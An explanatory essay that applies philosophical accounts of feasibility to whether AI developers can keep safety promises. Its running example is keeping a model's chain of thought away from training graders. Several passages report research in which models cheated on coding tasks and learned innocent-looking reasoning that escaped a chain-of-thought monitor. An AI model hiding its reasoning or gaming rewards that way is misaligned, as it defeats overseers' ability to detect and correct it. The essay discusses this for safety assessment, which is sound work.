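# How to judge whether a developer can reliably achieve a safety property

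## What is being judged when we ask whether a developer can achieve a safety property?

Companies that build advanced AI systems make promises about safety, such as that a model will refuse to help with biological weapons or that staff will finish a set of tests before release. A company can have little hope of keeping a promise even when the promise is wise, so governments, auditors and the companies themselves need some way to judge what a given developer can deliver. Philosophy and safety engineering both bear on this problem. Philosophers have analysed what it means for something to be feasible for an agent. Under a leading proposal, the conditional account, it means that the agent would have a good chance of success if it tried. Safety engineers examine the organisation's skills, its procedures and the incentives that keep its people doing the work.

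### Developers and safety properties

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI developer as any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems. That includes a two-person firm that adapts someone else's model, but the hard cases mostly concern organisations that build, train and release their own systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

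For convenience, we can speak of such an organisation as a single agent that tries, succeeds or gives up. *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (2007), by the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Nicholas Southwood, holds that it makes sense to call corporations agents, in a thin sense that doesn't depend on which deeper theory of agency is right. But *The feasibility issue*, Southwood's survey of the philosophical debate, notes that even if every member of a group can do her part, the members may still be unable to work together in the way success requires. In an AI company, for example, the manager who decides on a safeguard and the engineer who writes the training code may never have met.

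A safety property is a stated condition that a system, or the process that makes it, must meet for the risk of harm to stay acceptable. "Stated" matters, because nobody can check a promise to be safe. Here is one example of each main type:

- **Of a model:** it refuses every request for instructions to make a nerve agent, however the user words it.
- **Of a training process:** a particular kind of text never influences the scores that shape the model.
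- **Of an organisation:** when a tester reports dangerous behaviour, someone with the authority to halt the release reviews the report first.

An assessor has to look at different things for each of these. Properties of models are the hardest to confirm. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a review of AI safety research and its open problems, concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour, and that a model might behave worse than anything testers have found. It cites a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. A developer could therefore work hard at such a property without knowing whether it had succeeded. Properties of the training process are easier to confirm, because in principle an engineer can read the code and the logs. For properties of the organisation, an assessor must study how people respond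 to bad news. A company that discovers worrying behaviour might escalate it quickly, or might play it down to focus on other priorities. *Singapore Consensus 2026* notes that audits of these organisational properties are still uncommon.

### A running example

Suppose a company decides that, in its training process, the grader will never see a model's chain of thought.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding what it does well. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a customer guide to a service the company is now winding down, describes the process. The software gives the model a prompt and samples several responses. A grader, which is a program or another model, gives each response a numerical score. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. These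 steps repeat with further prompts.

In the guide's example, a model must answer questions about a fictional firm's security policy with a verdict (yes, no or needs review) and a short explanation. One grader compares the verdict with the correct one, letter by letter. A second grader, a language model, compares the explanation with a reference answer and returns a score between 0 and 1. Each score counts for half of the reward. If the policy doesn't cover encrypting data in transit but the model claims in its explanation that the firm does encrypt it, the explanation earns 0.5.

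The grading model receives only the text that engineers give it. Its instructions contain a slot, and an engineer specifies which part of the output fills it. In the security example, the slot contains only the explanation.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A developer "lets the grader see" this reasoning whenever the text ends up in the grader's input, even if no one intended it. An engineer who puts the model's whole output into that input, including the reasoning, has therefore broken the resolve not to let the grader see it.

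Readable reasoning helps people catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes experiments in which one model monitored another as it worked on coding tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it had the chain of thought than when it had only the actions. The reasoning often stated the plan outright. When the researchers then lowered the reward whenever the reasoning set off the monitor, cheating fell somewhat, but nearly all the cheating that remained went undetected. This is because training makes innocent-looking reasoning more common if it scores better, whatever the model goes on to do. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong pressure of this kind, and a company that keeps the reasoning away from its graders removes the most direct source of it.

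The resolve is an imperfect means to an end. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training a model to produce safe-looking answers can also teach it to produce safe-looking reasoning, even when the grader receives only the answers. A company could therefore keep its resolve fully and still lose some of what the resolve was meant to protect. Whether the company chose the right property is a separate question from whether it can achieve the one it chose.

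The example is a good test of the second matter because it requires care over what goes into each grader, in every training run, for as long as the company trains models, but no scientific discovery. Even so, *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists accidental leakage of the reasoning into grading among the ways developers could lose this means of oversight.

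### Four questions in one

"Can the company do it?" runs together at least four questions, and people who disagree about the answer are often answering different ones.

Achieving a safety property is *possible* if neither logic nor the laws of nature prevent it, and they plainly don't in the running example. But possibility is a weak test. Brennan and Southwood observe that nothing in logic or physics stops a person with no medical training from performing a delicate brain operation successfully, yet nobody would call the operation feasible for him.

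*Would the developer succeed if it tried?* The answer depends on the developer's skill, tools, staff and time, but not on its willingness. Another of Brennan and Southwood's cases shows why one might leave willingness out. A father is so lazy that on Saturday morning he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper instead of going to his daughter's hockey game. He could easily go, so his going is feasible even though it is unlikely.

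*Will the developer try, and keep trying?* Trying means making a sustained effort to achieve an outcome. A developer may never make that effort, may make it half-heartedly, or may abandon it without deciding to. For example, the company might announce its resolve in January, but by June have a new team rewriting the training software to meet a deadline and nobody assigned to check what reaches the graders. The company would then have stopped trying to keep its resolve, even though no one had withdrawn it.

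*Will it hold every time?* The word "never" covers every scored response in every training run. A company that usually succeeds may still be unlikely to succeed every time. If it has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the reasoning out of any one run, and the runs are independent, its chance of doing so in all of a hundred runs is about 37 per cent.

A little notation keeps the questions apart. Let T stand for "the developer tries" and S for "it succeeds". P(S) is the probability that the developer succeeds, all things considered, and P(S|T) is the probability that it succeeds given that it tries. In general,

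P(S) = P(T) × P(S|T) + P(not T) × P(S|not T).

When success needs an attempt, the chance of success without one is zero, the last term vanishes, and what remains is

P(S) = P(T) × P(S|T).

Two hypothetical companies are equally likely to keep the reasoning away from their graders, but for different reasons. The first has only a 0.6 chance of continuing to try, P(T), but a 0.95 chance of succeeding if it does, P(S|T). The second is more likely to keep trying, with P(T) = 0.95, but its software is so convoluted that P(S|T) is only 0.6. P(S) is 0.57 for both. Someone deciding only whether to rely on the promise may not care which company made it. The difference matters to anyone who wants to improve the odds, because the first company needs a reason to keep trying and the second needs better software.

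The formula needs two cautions. First, a developer can sometimes succeed without trying. A company that has never thought about the property may send its graders only the final answers because shorter texts cost less to process. That luck is welcome, but it is a poor basis for promising that the property will hold next year. Second, S must mean that the property holds throughout the stated period, and T that the developer keeps trying throughout it. If T meant only that the developer *began* to try, giving up halfway would count against P(S|T), and we would mistake lost motivation for inability.

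### Who needs the judgement

Developers need this judgment first, when they decide what to promise. Without it, they are guessing whether they can keep their promises. Many of their safety policies consist of if-then commitments, which are promises to put specified safeguards in place, or to stop, if a model reaches a specified level of capability. Broader pledges are also common. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House in the autumn of 2026, promising stronger internal controls and monitoring.

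Regulators face the same problem from outside. They can use a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bengio and colleagues note that developers or regulators can use one to decide whether to release a system. If a safety case relies on people being able to read the model's reasoning, it also relies on the developer's promise that graders never receive that reasoning, and it is only as good as the developer's ability to keep that promise. Independent reviewers can help by testing what developers claim about themselves.

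These people should not all handle the judgement in the same way. In Southwood's example, a journal editor may reasonably decide not to send a paper to Professor Procrastinate because he would never review it on time. It is different for Procrastinate to turn the paper down for that reason, even if he is right about himself. Similarly, a regulator who doubts that a company will keep trying has good reason not to rely on its promise. But the company's executives cannot treat their expected loss of interest as just another fact about the world, because whether the company keeps trying is partly up to them.

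Claims of inability also need careful reading. Southwood warns that people often call something infeasible when they have only shown that it is unlikely, or when they have substituted a harder task without saying so. In one of his examples, someone calls a carbon-neutral economy infeasible but means a carbon-neutral economy without higher petrol prices. Similarly, a company that says it cannot keep the model's reasoning away from its graders may mean that it cannot do so and still release the model in March.

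### Why "can" matters to "ought"

Whether a developer can achieve a safety property matters because of an old principle in ethics, "ought implies can". Brennan and Southwood defend a version on which an agent ought to do something in given circumstances only if doing it is feasible for that agent in those circumstances. If that is right, nobody can simply require a developer to do what it cannot do.

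The principle removes the requirement to do what a developer cannot do, but it does not excuse the developer from everything else. Someone who has carelessly missed the only flight that would have got him to a friend's wedding is no longer required to attend, but he probably ought to call and apologise. Similarly, suppose that a developer ought to train a certain model only if it can keep the reasoning away from the graders, and that it cannot. Then no one can require it to train the model with the safeguard, but it ought not to train the model at all. The first premise does not follow from the principle. It depends on how much harm the missing safeguard would risk, and a developer may dispute it. But a developer that accepts the premise cannot use its inability to justify training the model anyway.

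Some philosophers reject the principle because it seems to reward people who disable themselves. In a case that Brennan and Southwood take from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Adams promises to meet Brown at six o'clock, then goes to a film at five in a cinema 65 minutes away. By a quarter to six he cannot keep the promise, so the principle seems to free him from it. Brennan and Southwood reply that it would be pointless to advise him to be there at six. He should ring Brown and apologise, and he may still deserve blame for having gone to the film. Southwood has since argued that feasibility limits what we can sensibly tell an agent to do, but need not limit what we can criticise the agent for. On either view, a company that dismissed the engineers who checked its graders could not cite their absence as a defence. It would have to stop training until it had replaced them, and it would still be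 responsible for the dismissals.

The argument assumes that stopping is feasible. A developer might say that a pause is impossible because its competitors are close behind. Usually that shows only that the developer is very unlikely to pause, as in the example of the father and the hockey game.

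## Why define feasibility as the chance of success given an attempt?

Brennan and Southwood wanted a meaning of "feasible" that would fit "ought implies can". They rejected two simpler definitions before settling on the conditional account.

Defining feasible as possible correctly excludes squaring the circle and levitating to the moon, but wrongly includes successful brain surgery by someone with no medical training. Defining it as sufficiently probable correctly excludes the surgery, but also wrongly excludes the lazy father's trip to the hockey game.

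Both events are improbable, so probability alone can't separate them. The surgeon would fail even if he tried, whereas the father won't try. Brennan and Southwood therefore define an action as feasible when the agent has a "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". If both men tried, the surgeon's chance of success would still be minute, but the father's would be high.

This argument works by elimination from a short list of candidates, so it may have missed a better definition. Brennan and Southwood recognize this. They say the definition gives the right answer in most of the troublesome cases, and they add in a footnote that new counterexamples may force amendments or even show that no interesting analysis of feasibility exists.

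Many philosophers regard a different example, from David Estlund, as the decisive objection to defining feasibility as plain probability. *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey, 2025) quotes it. Dancing like a chicken in front of your boss is easy, but you will almost certainly never do it. *Feasibility* (Stemplowska, 2016) makes the case more extreme by supposing that nothing anyone could offer would induce Stemplowska to dance that way in front of her students. The chance that she will do it is then close to zero, yet the dance is as easy as ever. This example is better than the lazy father because we disapprove of him, and that might be why we insist that he could go. Nobody has a duty to dance like a chicken, so our judgement that she could do it doesn't depend on blame.

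A company whose executives do not care whether graders see the chain of thought may likewise have almost no chance of hiding it from the graders. If feasibility were the plain probability of success, the executives' indifference would make the task infeasible, and by "ought implies can" they would not be required to do it.

In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith (2012) assumes an attempt mainly because she does not want to let agents "off the moral hook". Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, accepts her conclusion but not her reason. Lawford-Smith also holds that feasibility is independent of desirability, and if it is, we cannot use who deserves blame to decide what counts towards feasibility. Silva suggests relying instead on a non-moral view of ability, on which a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried.

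Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, proposes a more careful version, in which a person is able to do something if they would tend to succeed when they tried and did not give up. Because of "tend to", a lucky success doesn't show ability. Someone could draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack at the first attempt, but nobody has the ability to do it. The Estlund definition also doesn't treat people as unable to do something just because they would give up. Stemplowska gets the same result by counting only an appropriately sustained attempt as trying.

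### Hard and soft constraints

Brennan and Southwood devote only a few paragraphs to their definition. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Gilabert and Lawford-Smith turned the idea into two tests, one for whether something is feasible at all and one for comparing how feasible different things are. The tests rely on a distinction between hard constraints, which make an outcome impossible, and soft constraints, which only make it less likely.

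- **The binary test:** an action that would bring about an outcome is feasible for an agent only if it is compatible with every hard constraint.
- **The scalar test:** one outcome is more feasible than another if, given the soft constraints, the agent concerned is more likely to bring it about on trying.

Lawford-Smith later wrote both tests as probabilities. Let O be an outcome and A an action open to some agent. O is feasible in the binary sense if P(O|A) > 0 for at least one A. Its degree of feasibility is the highest P(O|A) among the available actions. To judge how feasible it is for someone to break a window, we should imagine her throwing a brick at it rather than staring at it.

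Her main example is a vineyard where someone must pick all the grapes before they spoil. A fruit-pickers' union with nothing else to do would very probably succeed. A single picker would almost certainly fail, however hard she worked, but a cautious assessor may hesitate to put her chance at exactly zero. Both then pass the binary test, and only the scalar test shows how much their chances differ.

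Some hard constraints, such as the laws of nature, hold for everyone at all times. Others hold only for a while, or only for a particular agent, such as the absolute limit of a builder's budget or the fact that a person knows only her own language. Soft constraints include economic conditions, institutions, culture and other people's motivation.

An agent's own lack of motivation does not make an action less feasible for that agent. For Lawford-Smith, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift North Korea's restrictions on leaving the country, because he need only choose to. It is not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because that depends on Kim lifting the restrictions, which he is not going to do. This rule has an awkward consequence for companies. Suppose that product managers refuse to delay a launch while engineers separate a model's reasoning from its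 answers. For the safety team, the refusal is a soft constraint that makes the safeguard less feasible. For the company as a whole, the refusal is the agent's own reluctance, so it does not affect feasibility. The head of safety may therefore be right to say the safeguard isn't feasible, even though the chief executive would be wrong to say so.

The effort an action takes does not affect its feasibility either. Lawford-Smith imagines a man who could stage his wife's favourite opera in a desperate attempt to save their marriage. It would take all his time and money, but he has enough of both to do it. Doubling one's money by betting on black at a casino takes no effort, yet it works slightly less than half the time. By this standard, a developer that rejects a safeguard because it would take forty engineers off other work has not shown that the safeguard is infeasible.

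Feasibility can also change with time. Someone who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it today, but she can enrol in a class now and learn to speak it later. Similarly, a company's training software might pass the reasoning and the answer to every grader as a single block of text. The company may be unable to keep the reasoning from the graders in tonight's run but able to do so after a three-month rewrite of the software. If it says "we can't" when it means "we can't yet", it conceals that it could start the rewrite now.

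### Objections to the distinction

Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, finds the account plausible but suggests that it shifts the difficulties onto the meanings of "hard", "soft" and "trying". The political philosopher David Wiens goes further and thinks it is a mistake to separate hard constraints from soft ones. As Silva reports the argument, hard limits lie behind constraints that look soft because people can change them, such as money, institutions and motivation. The world has a finite stock of each, there are only so many ways to turn one into another, and whatever we use for one goal we cannot use for the next.

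Silva replies that not every financial obstacle is hard just because some are. The United States has the resources for a fairer and more efficient health system, and other countries have shown how to run one. The obstacles are political culture and vested interests, which persuasion and bargaining could change. Resources also belong to particular agents. A small group of volunteers may have to choose between campaigning for electoral reform and campaigning for health reform, while a senator only has to vote for the bill.

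Wiens's point about competing goals is harder to dismiss. Silva answers that we should assess each goal separately, and leave the question of which combinations are achievable until we decide what to do. In Silva's example, I can judge whether I could bake a chocolate cake on Sunday without first checking that I could also cook all my other favourite dishes. That is reasonable for cooking. But Hamlin notes that actions may each be feasible alone and not together, and a developer's safety promises are likely to be like that. A company with six suitable engineers might be able to audit every grader or test every new model thoroughly before release, but not both. An assessor who considered each promise only separately would approve both.

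Stemplowska objects that the lucky amateur surgeon seems to pass the binary test. Silva replies that the surgeon fails it, because the account concerns intentional action and so presupposes the necessary knowledge and skill. This amendment is sensible but hard to find in the formula, and Silva concedes that a 0.001 per cent chance is still greater than zero. Lawford-Smith herself keeps the binary test weak so that nobody abandons a very good outcome too early, and she relies on the scalar test for most purposes.

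Wiens also doubts that anything infeasible now can become feasible later, because if a route exists, however long, the outcome was feasible all along. Silva's counterexample is same-sex marriage in the United States. Support rose from 12.6 per cent in 1988 to 54.9 per cent in 2014, partly because younger generations replaced older ones, and Silva argues that legalisation was not highly feasible in the 1980s by any series of steps. The example works because nobody planned much of the change. Wiens seems to be right about cases where the agent can make the change itself, as with the company's software. It would be clearer to say that the safeguard is feasible now, by a route that takes three months.

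### How likely is likely enough?

Brennan and Southwood require a "reasonable" probability of success but give no figure. Stemplowska assumes at least 50 per cent, for convenience, and says that the true threshold may be higher or lower. In one of her examples, two people sit in separate rooms, each with a row of 1,000 numbered buttons. They will save a third person's life if they press the same number, but they cannot communicate. Their chance of success is one in a thousand, and the rescue does not seem feasible. This becomes less obvious with fewer buttons. With two buttons each, their chance is 50 per cent, and some people may want to call the rescue feasible.

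We could avoid the problem by speaking only of degrees of feasibility, as Lawford-Smith does, but a regulator who must approve or refuse a plan needs a threshold. *Non-Ideal Accessibility* (Lawford-Smith 2013), a paper on a related notion, considers letting the context set the threshold.

High stakes can justify making an attempt despite poor odds, but they can also justify demanding good odds before relying on success. Someone trapped in a burning building should try the door even if it is probably locked. But a regulator who lets a company train a dangerous model because of a promised safeguard should want much better than an even chance that the safeguard will hold.

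The verdict also depends on how we describe the task. The company with a 99 per cent chance of keeping the reasoning out of any one training run easily passes Stemplowska's threshold if the task covers a single run, but fails it if the task covers a hundred.

### Those who try and those who might

P(S|T) can mean two different things. The standard definition is a ratio:

P(S|T) = P(S and T) / P(T).

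This is the evidential reading, which gives the rate of success among cases where a developer tries. On the counterfactual reading, P(S|T) is the chance that *this* developer would succeed if it tried, whether or not it ever does. *Non-Ideal Accessibility* mentions both readings and a proof by the philosopher David Lewis that a conditional probability is not in general equal to the probability of a conditional statement.

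The two readings differ when only the best-equipped companies try. Suppose that twenty companies out of a hundred have excellent engineers, and each would have a 0.9 chance of keeping the reasoning away from its graders. The other eighty have poor engineers and would each have a 0.2 chance. If only the twenty strong companies try, we should expect eighteen successes in twenty attempts, so the evidential figure is 0.9. For any of the weak companies, though, the counterfactual figure is 0.2. If all hundred tried, we should expect 34 successes (18 + 16). Someone who looked only at the record of attempts would conclude that the task was easy, even though each of the eighty weak companies would probably fail at it.

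The same thing can happen within one company. Suppose its engineers separate the reasoning from the answers only in small, simple runs, when they have time to spare, and they nearly always succeed. We can infer little from that record about what would happen if they tried it in the company's largest run, with a deadline approaching.

The conditional account has to be read counterfactually because it must cover agents that are unwilling to try. If a company is certain not to try, P(T) is zero, so the ratio that defines the conditional probability is undefined. Estlund's definition of ability is counterfactual. Lawford-Smith states her tests as conditional probabilities, but says in a note that she could replace them with counterfactuals if they caused trouble.

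Assessors, however, mostly have records of actual attempts. To use those records to judge a company that has not tried, they need to compare it with companies that had similar staff, software and deadlines when they tried. They also need to specify what sort of attempt P(S|T) assumes, including what is held fixed, because the figure means little otherwise. A weak company that tried for a week would use the engineers it has, but over a year it might hire better ones, and its chance could be much higher than 0.2.

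### A feasible task that the other firm is likelier to complete

Even when we know P(S|T) exactly, it can be the wrong number to use. Two hypothetical firms have both promised to keep the chain of thought away from their graders for a year, and neither can succeed without trying.

| | Chance of trying, P(T) | Chance of success if it tries, P(S\|T) | Overall chance of success, P(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
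| Firm A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Firm B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

On the conditional account, the task is three times as feasible for A as for B, even though B is three times as likely to complete it. With Stemplowska's threshold of 50 per cent, the task is feasible for A but not for B.

The figures don't contradict each other. According to Carey, people judge feasibility for different purposes. To allocate blame, we need the chance of success given an attempt, but to predict or plan, we need the actual chance of success, which includes the chance that the agent will try. Carey gives the example of activists who want to abolish capital punishment. They have good reason to think that appeals to human dignity won't move enough voters, but that complaints about the cost will. They may blame the voters for this, since the voters could have responded to the better argument, but it would be irresponsible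 to plan the campaign as if they were going to.

A regulator deciding whether to rely on either firm's promise should therefore look at P(S). B is more likely to succeed, although 0.27 is far too low for a safeguard that matters. Someone deciding what help to offer needs both P(T) and P(S|T). Lending A enough engineers to make success certain whenever it tried would raise its overall chance only from 0.09 to 0.1. If the same help raised B's P(S|T) to 0.9, B's overall chance would rise from 0.27 to 0.81.

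The executives of firm A should usually start from P(S|T), because it measures how likely they are to succeed if they try. But they shouldn't ignore P(T) altogether. Carey allows that people who know their motivation is unstable may sensibly predict it, and may then make it harder for themselves to waver. For instance, A's executives might give an outside auditor access to the grader inputs before their own interest fades.

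An investigator who arrives after both firms have failed should go back to P(S|T). If A never tried, it has little excuse, because it would very probably have succeeded. If B made a sustained attempt, it has a better excuse, but it may still be at fault for something it did earlier. Carey argues that when we criticise people for not doing what they had themselves made infeasible, we do so because they could have acted differently earlier. If B's chance was only 0.3 because it had neglected its training software for two years, the investigator should ask how feasible it was to maintain the software during those years.

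The harsh verdict on A also depends on A having been able to bring itself to try. If it could not, the 0.9 is the chance of success in an attempt that A was unable to make, and it's much less clear that the task was feasible for A.

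## What goes wrong when the agent cannot try, or stops trying?

The conditional account measures the chance of success in an attempt, so it is little help in judging an agent that could not make the attempt or would not finish it. Philosophers have argued mostly about agents that cannot start. With AI companies, the bigger worry is probably that they will give up, because a promise about how a company trains its models may have to hold for years.

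### People who cannot choose

In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of small, round, red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. Nothing is wrong with his hand, so he would succeed in taking one if he chose to. But he cannot choose to, so he is unable to touch one. In *Ability and Volitional Incapacity* (2016), Southwood and Gilabert pair this example with one from Susan Wolf, in which a person attacked on a dark street would scream if she chose to, but is too paralysed by fear even to consider it.

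Both cases are counterexamples to the idea that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. The conditional account of feasibility has the same form as that idea. For Wolf's victim, P(S|T) is close to 1, so the account implies that screaming is highly feasible for her, even though she seems unable to scream.

Requiring that the agent also be able to try doesn't fix the definition if "able" still means "would succeed if she tried". She would then be able to try only if she would try if she tried to try, which raises the same question about trying to try, and so on without end. Southwood and Gilabert therefore say that being incapable of a choice must mean something else. One possibility they mention is a robust disposition not to make it.

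Ordinary exhaustion can make a person unable to try, just as an unusual phobia can. Stemplowska points out that after long enough without sleep, a person can no longer will herself to stay awake, whatever anyone offers her. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith wrote that people can always try, but this seems to be false.

Wiens (2012), in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, argues more broadly that people often call something infeasible because of what stops anyone from attempting it. An account of feasibility that assumes someone makes the attempt can't capture those judgements. In one of his examples, an economist said that closing loopholes in the American tax code was more politically feasible than raising taxes on millionaires. Legislators know how to raise taxes, so the economist was talking about whether they would do it.

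Lawford-Smith assumed that the agent tries, on the grounds that we shouldn't morally excuse agents. Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, calls this reasoning circular, because the dispute is about whether people who cannot bring themselves to try are excused.

A company can be unable to try because its decision-making is deadlocked. Suppose that only the two founders, who have equal votes, can authorise the work of separating a model's reasoning from what its graders see, and that they have fallen out and block each other's every proposal. The engineers would have a 0.9 chance of success if they were told to start, but nobody can tell them to. An assessor who reported 0.9 as the company's chance would be misleading readers, because that figure assumes the work has been authorised. The company needs to change its rule about who can approve work, and hiring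 more engineers wouldn't help.

### Able to scream, but unable to bring herself to

Some philosophers think we misjudge these cases. Kadri Vihvelin holds that Wolf's victim *is* able to scream: "She knows how to scream; she doesn't have laryngitis." The victim lacks the ability to *bring herself* to scream. On this view, we confuse the two abilities, and the conditional account is right.

Southwood and Gilabert answer with a dilemma about what "bringing oneself" to do something involves.

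Suppose it involves a deliberate choice, one that results from reasoning. Then Vihvelin is right that the victim could lack this and still be able to scream, because she might scream spontaneously. But the conditional account must then say that people are able to do what they would do if they deliberately chose to, and that is false. If a friend throws a cricket ball at you as you come through her front door, you may be able to catch it, even though it would be past you if you stopped to deliberate.

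Suppose instead that it involves choice of any kind, including the split-second choice to catch a ball. That deals with the cricket ball, but every intentional action needs a choice in this sense. Someone who is incapable of choosing to scream would then have no way to scream intentionally, and it is hard to see how she could still be able to do it. Vihvelin might insist that people keep an ability even when they have no way to exercise it. But by the same reasoning, the victim would still be able to bring herself to scream, and then there would be no second ability for us to have confused with the first.

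I see no easy answer to the second half of the dilemma, and the wider search for a better conditional has not gone well either. Kearl and Wallace argue that the best recent versions still face counterexamples and tacitly assume the ability to perform basic actions.

Southwood and Gilabert say that the conditional account needs some other defence, not that we must abandon it. They mention one of their own, which is to apply the account only where nothing makes the agent incapable of trying. An assessor could follow that rule by first checking that the company is able to authorise and begin the work, and only then estimating P(S|T). The drawback is that the account then doesn't cover a company that fails the first check.

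### Selfish Bill

However, if we count every failure of will as inability, bad motives can excuse people from their obligations. Estlund imagines Bill, who dumps his household garbage by the side of the road. Bill has no phobia or compulsion. He is deeply selfish, and although he wishes he had more willpower, he can't bring himself to take the garbage to the dump. It would be silly for him to claim that he is therefore allowed to leave it by the road. But if "can't bring himself to" meant "can't", and "ought" implies "can", he would be right. Estlund concludes that Bill is able to dispose of his garbage properly and merely can't will it.

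It makes no difference how many people are like Bill. Estlund pictures Nina behind him in a queue with the same excuse, then Kim, and eventually the whole of humanity. Each gets the same answer as Bill, so the length of the queue adds nothing. AI companies could form a similar queue. If one company's eagerness to release a model does not cancel its duty to keep a safeguard, the equal eagerness of its competitors doesn't cancel it either. (Competitors might matter in another way, by changing what a delay would cost or achieve, but that is a different argument.)

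Estlund also distinguishes between cancelling a requirement and excusing a failure to meet it. Someone could save several lives by walking across a glass bridge high above a canyon, but a fear of heights stops him. The fear may reduce the blame he deserves, but he still ought to have crossed. It excuses him only if it is general. If he could have crossed to save a cat, or a person of his own race, we should think much worse of him.

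A company's past releases can help check its claim that it could not bring itself to delay a release while engineers inspected its graders. If it delayed the previous release for six weeks over a pricing dispute, then it can tolerate delay but lacked concern for the safeguard.

Bill's case shows that some failures of will leave ability intact, but not that all do. Estlund sets aside "clinical" cases such as phobias and addictions, which he allows may cancel a requirement. Stemplowska objects that this only postpones the problem, because we must either assume without argument that people in all other cases are merely unwilling, or still find a way to tell the unwilling from the unable.

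### Giving up in good faith

Wiens proposes to tell them apart by the quality of their efforts. Danny starts a book, finds after a week that writing is hard, and can't be bothered to continue. Claudia, whose prose is impeccable, works on a book for a year until despair and lack of confidence make her give up. She starts another a couple of years later and gives up in the same way, and this happens several more times. Danny may well be able to write a book, but Wiens thinks Claudia is not, just as someone who can run a mile may be unable to run a marathon.

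By his definition, people can do something if they would tend to succeed when they repeatedly tried in good faith. Danny didn't try in good faith during his week, so we can't infer anything about his ability from it. Claudia has tried in good faith for years and keeps failing, which is evidence that she lacks the ability.

Wiens extends the argument to groups, which brings it closer to the case of a company. In his example, a paranoid dictator would fall if only two per cent of the population joined a sustained protest, though nobody knows this. Maggie is typical of the two per cent most committed to overthrowing him. She repeatedly resolves to tell her husband or her closest friend that she wants to organise a protest, but each time she thinks about informers and labour camps and stays silent. Wiens argues that if even people like Maggie can't speak, their society is unable to build a democracy,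 however easy it would be for each of them to walk into a public square.

A safety procedure that relies on junior staff to report a powerful manager could fail for the same reason. Perhaps none of them can bring themselves to send the report, even though they all know how.

Estlund (2015) argues in *Reply to Wiens* that this definition counts too many people as unable. In one example, Tal gives up his law practice to write a book, works hard at it for months, and then reluctantly decides that he would rather be a lawyer. He tried in good faith and would probably make the same decision again, but he chose not to write a book, which is different from being unable to. In another, Janna correctly believes that she ought to keep her investments out of apartheid South Africa. She does so for a long time, forgoing tens of thousands of dollars, but eventually gives in. On Wiens's definition, she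 was unable to hold out and so was not required to.

Janna is the character who most resembles a company under commercial pressure, and Estlund seems right about her. A developer that made real sacrifices to protect its graders for two years and then stopped has behaved better than one that never tried, but it hasn't shown that it was unable to continue.

Estlund accepts that fear can make people unable to act. Most people climbing a very tall ladder reach a point where they are very reluctant to go on, but they are still able to climb, because they would get further if they kept trying. Higher up, they can no longer think straight, and trying harder would not help. Similarly, Maggie is unable to speak if fear takes away her voice or her judgement, but not if she merely decides to stop.

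The sharpest disagreement is about cruelty. People who gave in to cruel impulses only after an earnest struggle would count as unable to refrain under Wiens's definition, so morality could not forbid their cruelty. Wiens suggests in a footnote that "ought implies can" may apply only to duties to act, not to duties to refrain. Estlund answers that people can also be cruel by doing nothing, for instance when they could easily rescue someone from vicious ridicule. Wiens has no good reply to this, at least where the question is what people ought to do.

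Even if the definition were right, it would be hard to apply. Stemplowska doubts that anyone can identify a good-faith attempt. People may deceive themselves about whether they are trying, like someone who "struggles" against a pleasant temptation. Observers can count the sacrifices people made, but can always sensibly ask whether they were still unwilling. She suspects that only complex neurological data could settle the question, if anything can, and proposes asking instead whether any incentive would have moved the agent.

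The difficulty is a little less severe with companies than with Claudia, because companies deliberate partly in writing. An assessor who can read the minutes may find out whether the work stopped because the engineers had run out of ideas or because a product manager wanted them elsewhere. Executives can still deceive themselves like anyone else, and a large safety budget doesn't prove that they meant to let the safety team stop a launch.

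### What "sustained" assumes

Estlund and Stemplowska both count only sustained effort as trying, so that laziness isn't mistaken for inability. P(S|T) therefore doesn't measure whether the effort will last, so agents that start and then give up need separate treatment.

To see where the information goes, let B mean that a developer begins to try, K that it keeps trying to the end, and S that it succeeds. If success requires sustained effort, then

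P(S) = P(B) × P(K|B) × P(S|B and K).

P(S|T) is the last factor alone if "trying" means a sustained attempt, but the product of the last two if it means making a start. The definition determines whether P(S|T) includes the risk of giving up, but it doesn't reduce that risk. An assessor who uses the last factor as her forecast assumes that the risk is zero.

### Professor Procrastinate

Professor Procrastinate, whom the journal editor in Southwood's example sensibly avoided, is the classic example of someone who could finish but won't. Holly Goldman devised the original case in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 paper *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* made it famous.

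The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a version in which a graduate student asks Procrastinate to review a paper that the student will soon present as a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees and does the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If he declines, someone else will provide mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If he agrees and never does it, the student will get no job at all. Procrastinate is able to review the paper, but if he agrees, he will freely put it off forever.

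*Actualists* say that he ought to decline, because the outcome would in fact be better if he declined than if he agreed. *Possibilists* say that he ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to him. The two sides can agree about what he is able to do and still disagree about whether his own future failings should affect what he ought to do now.

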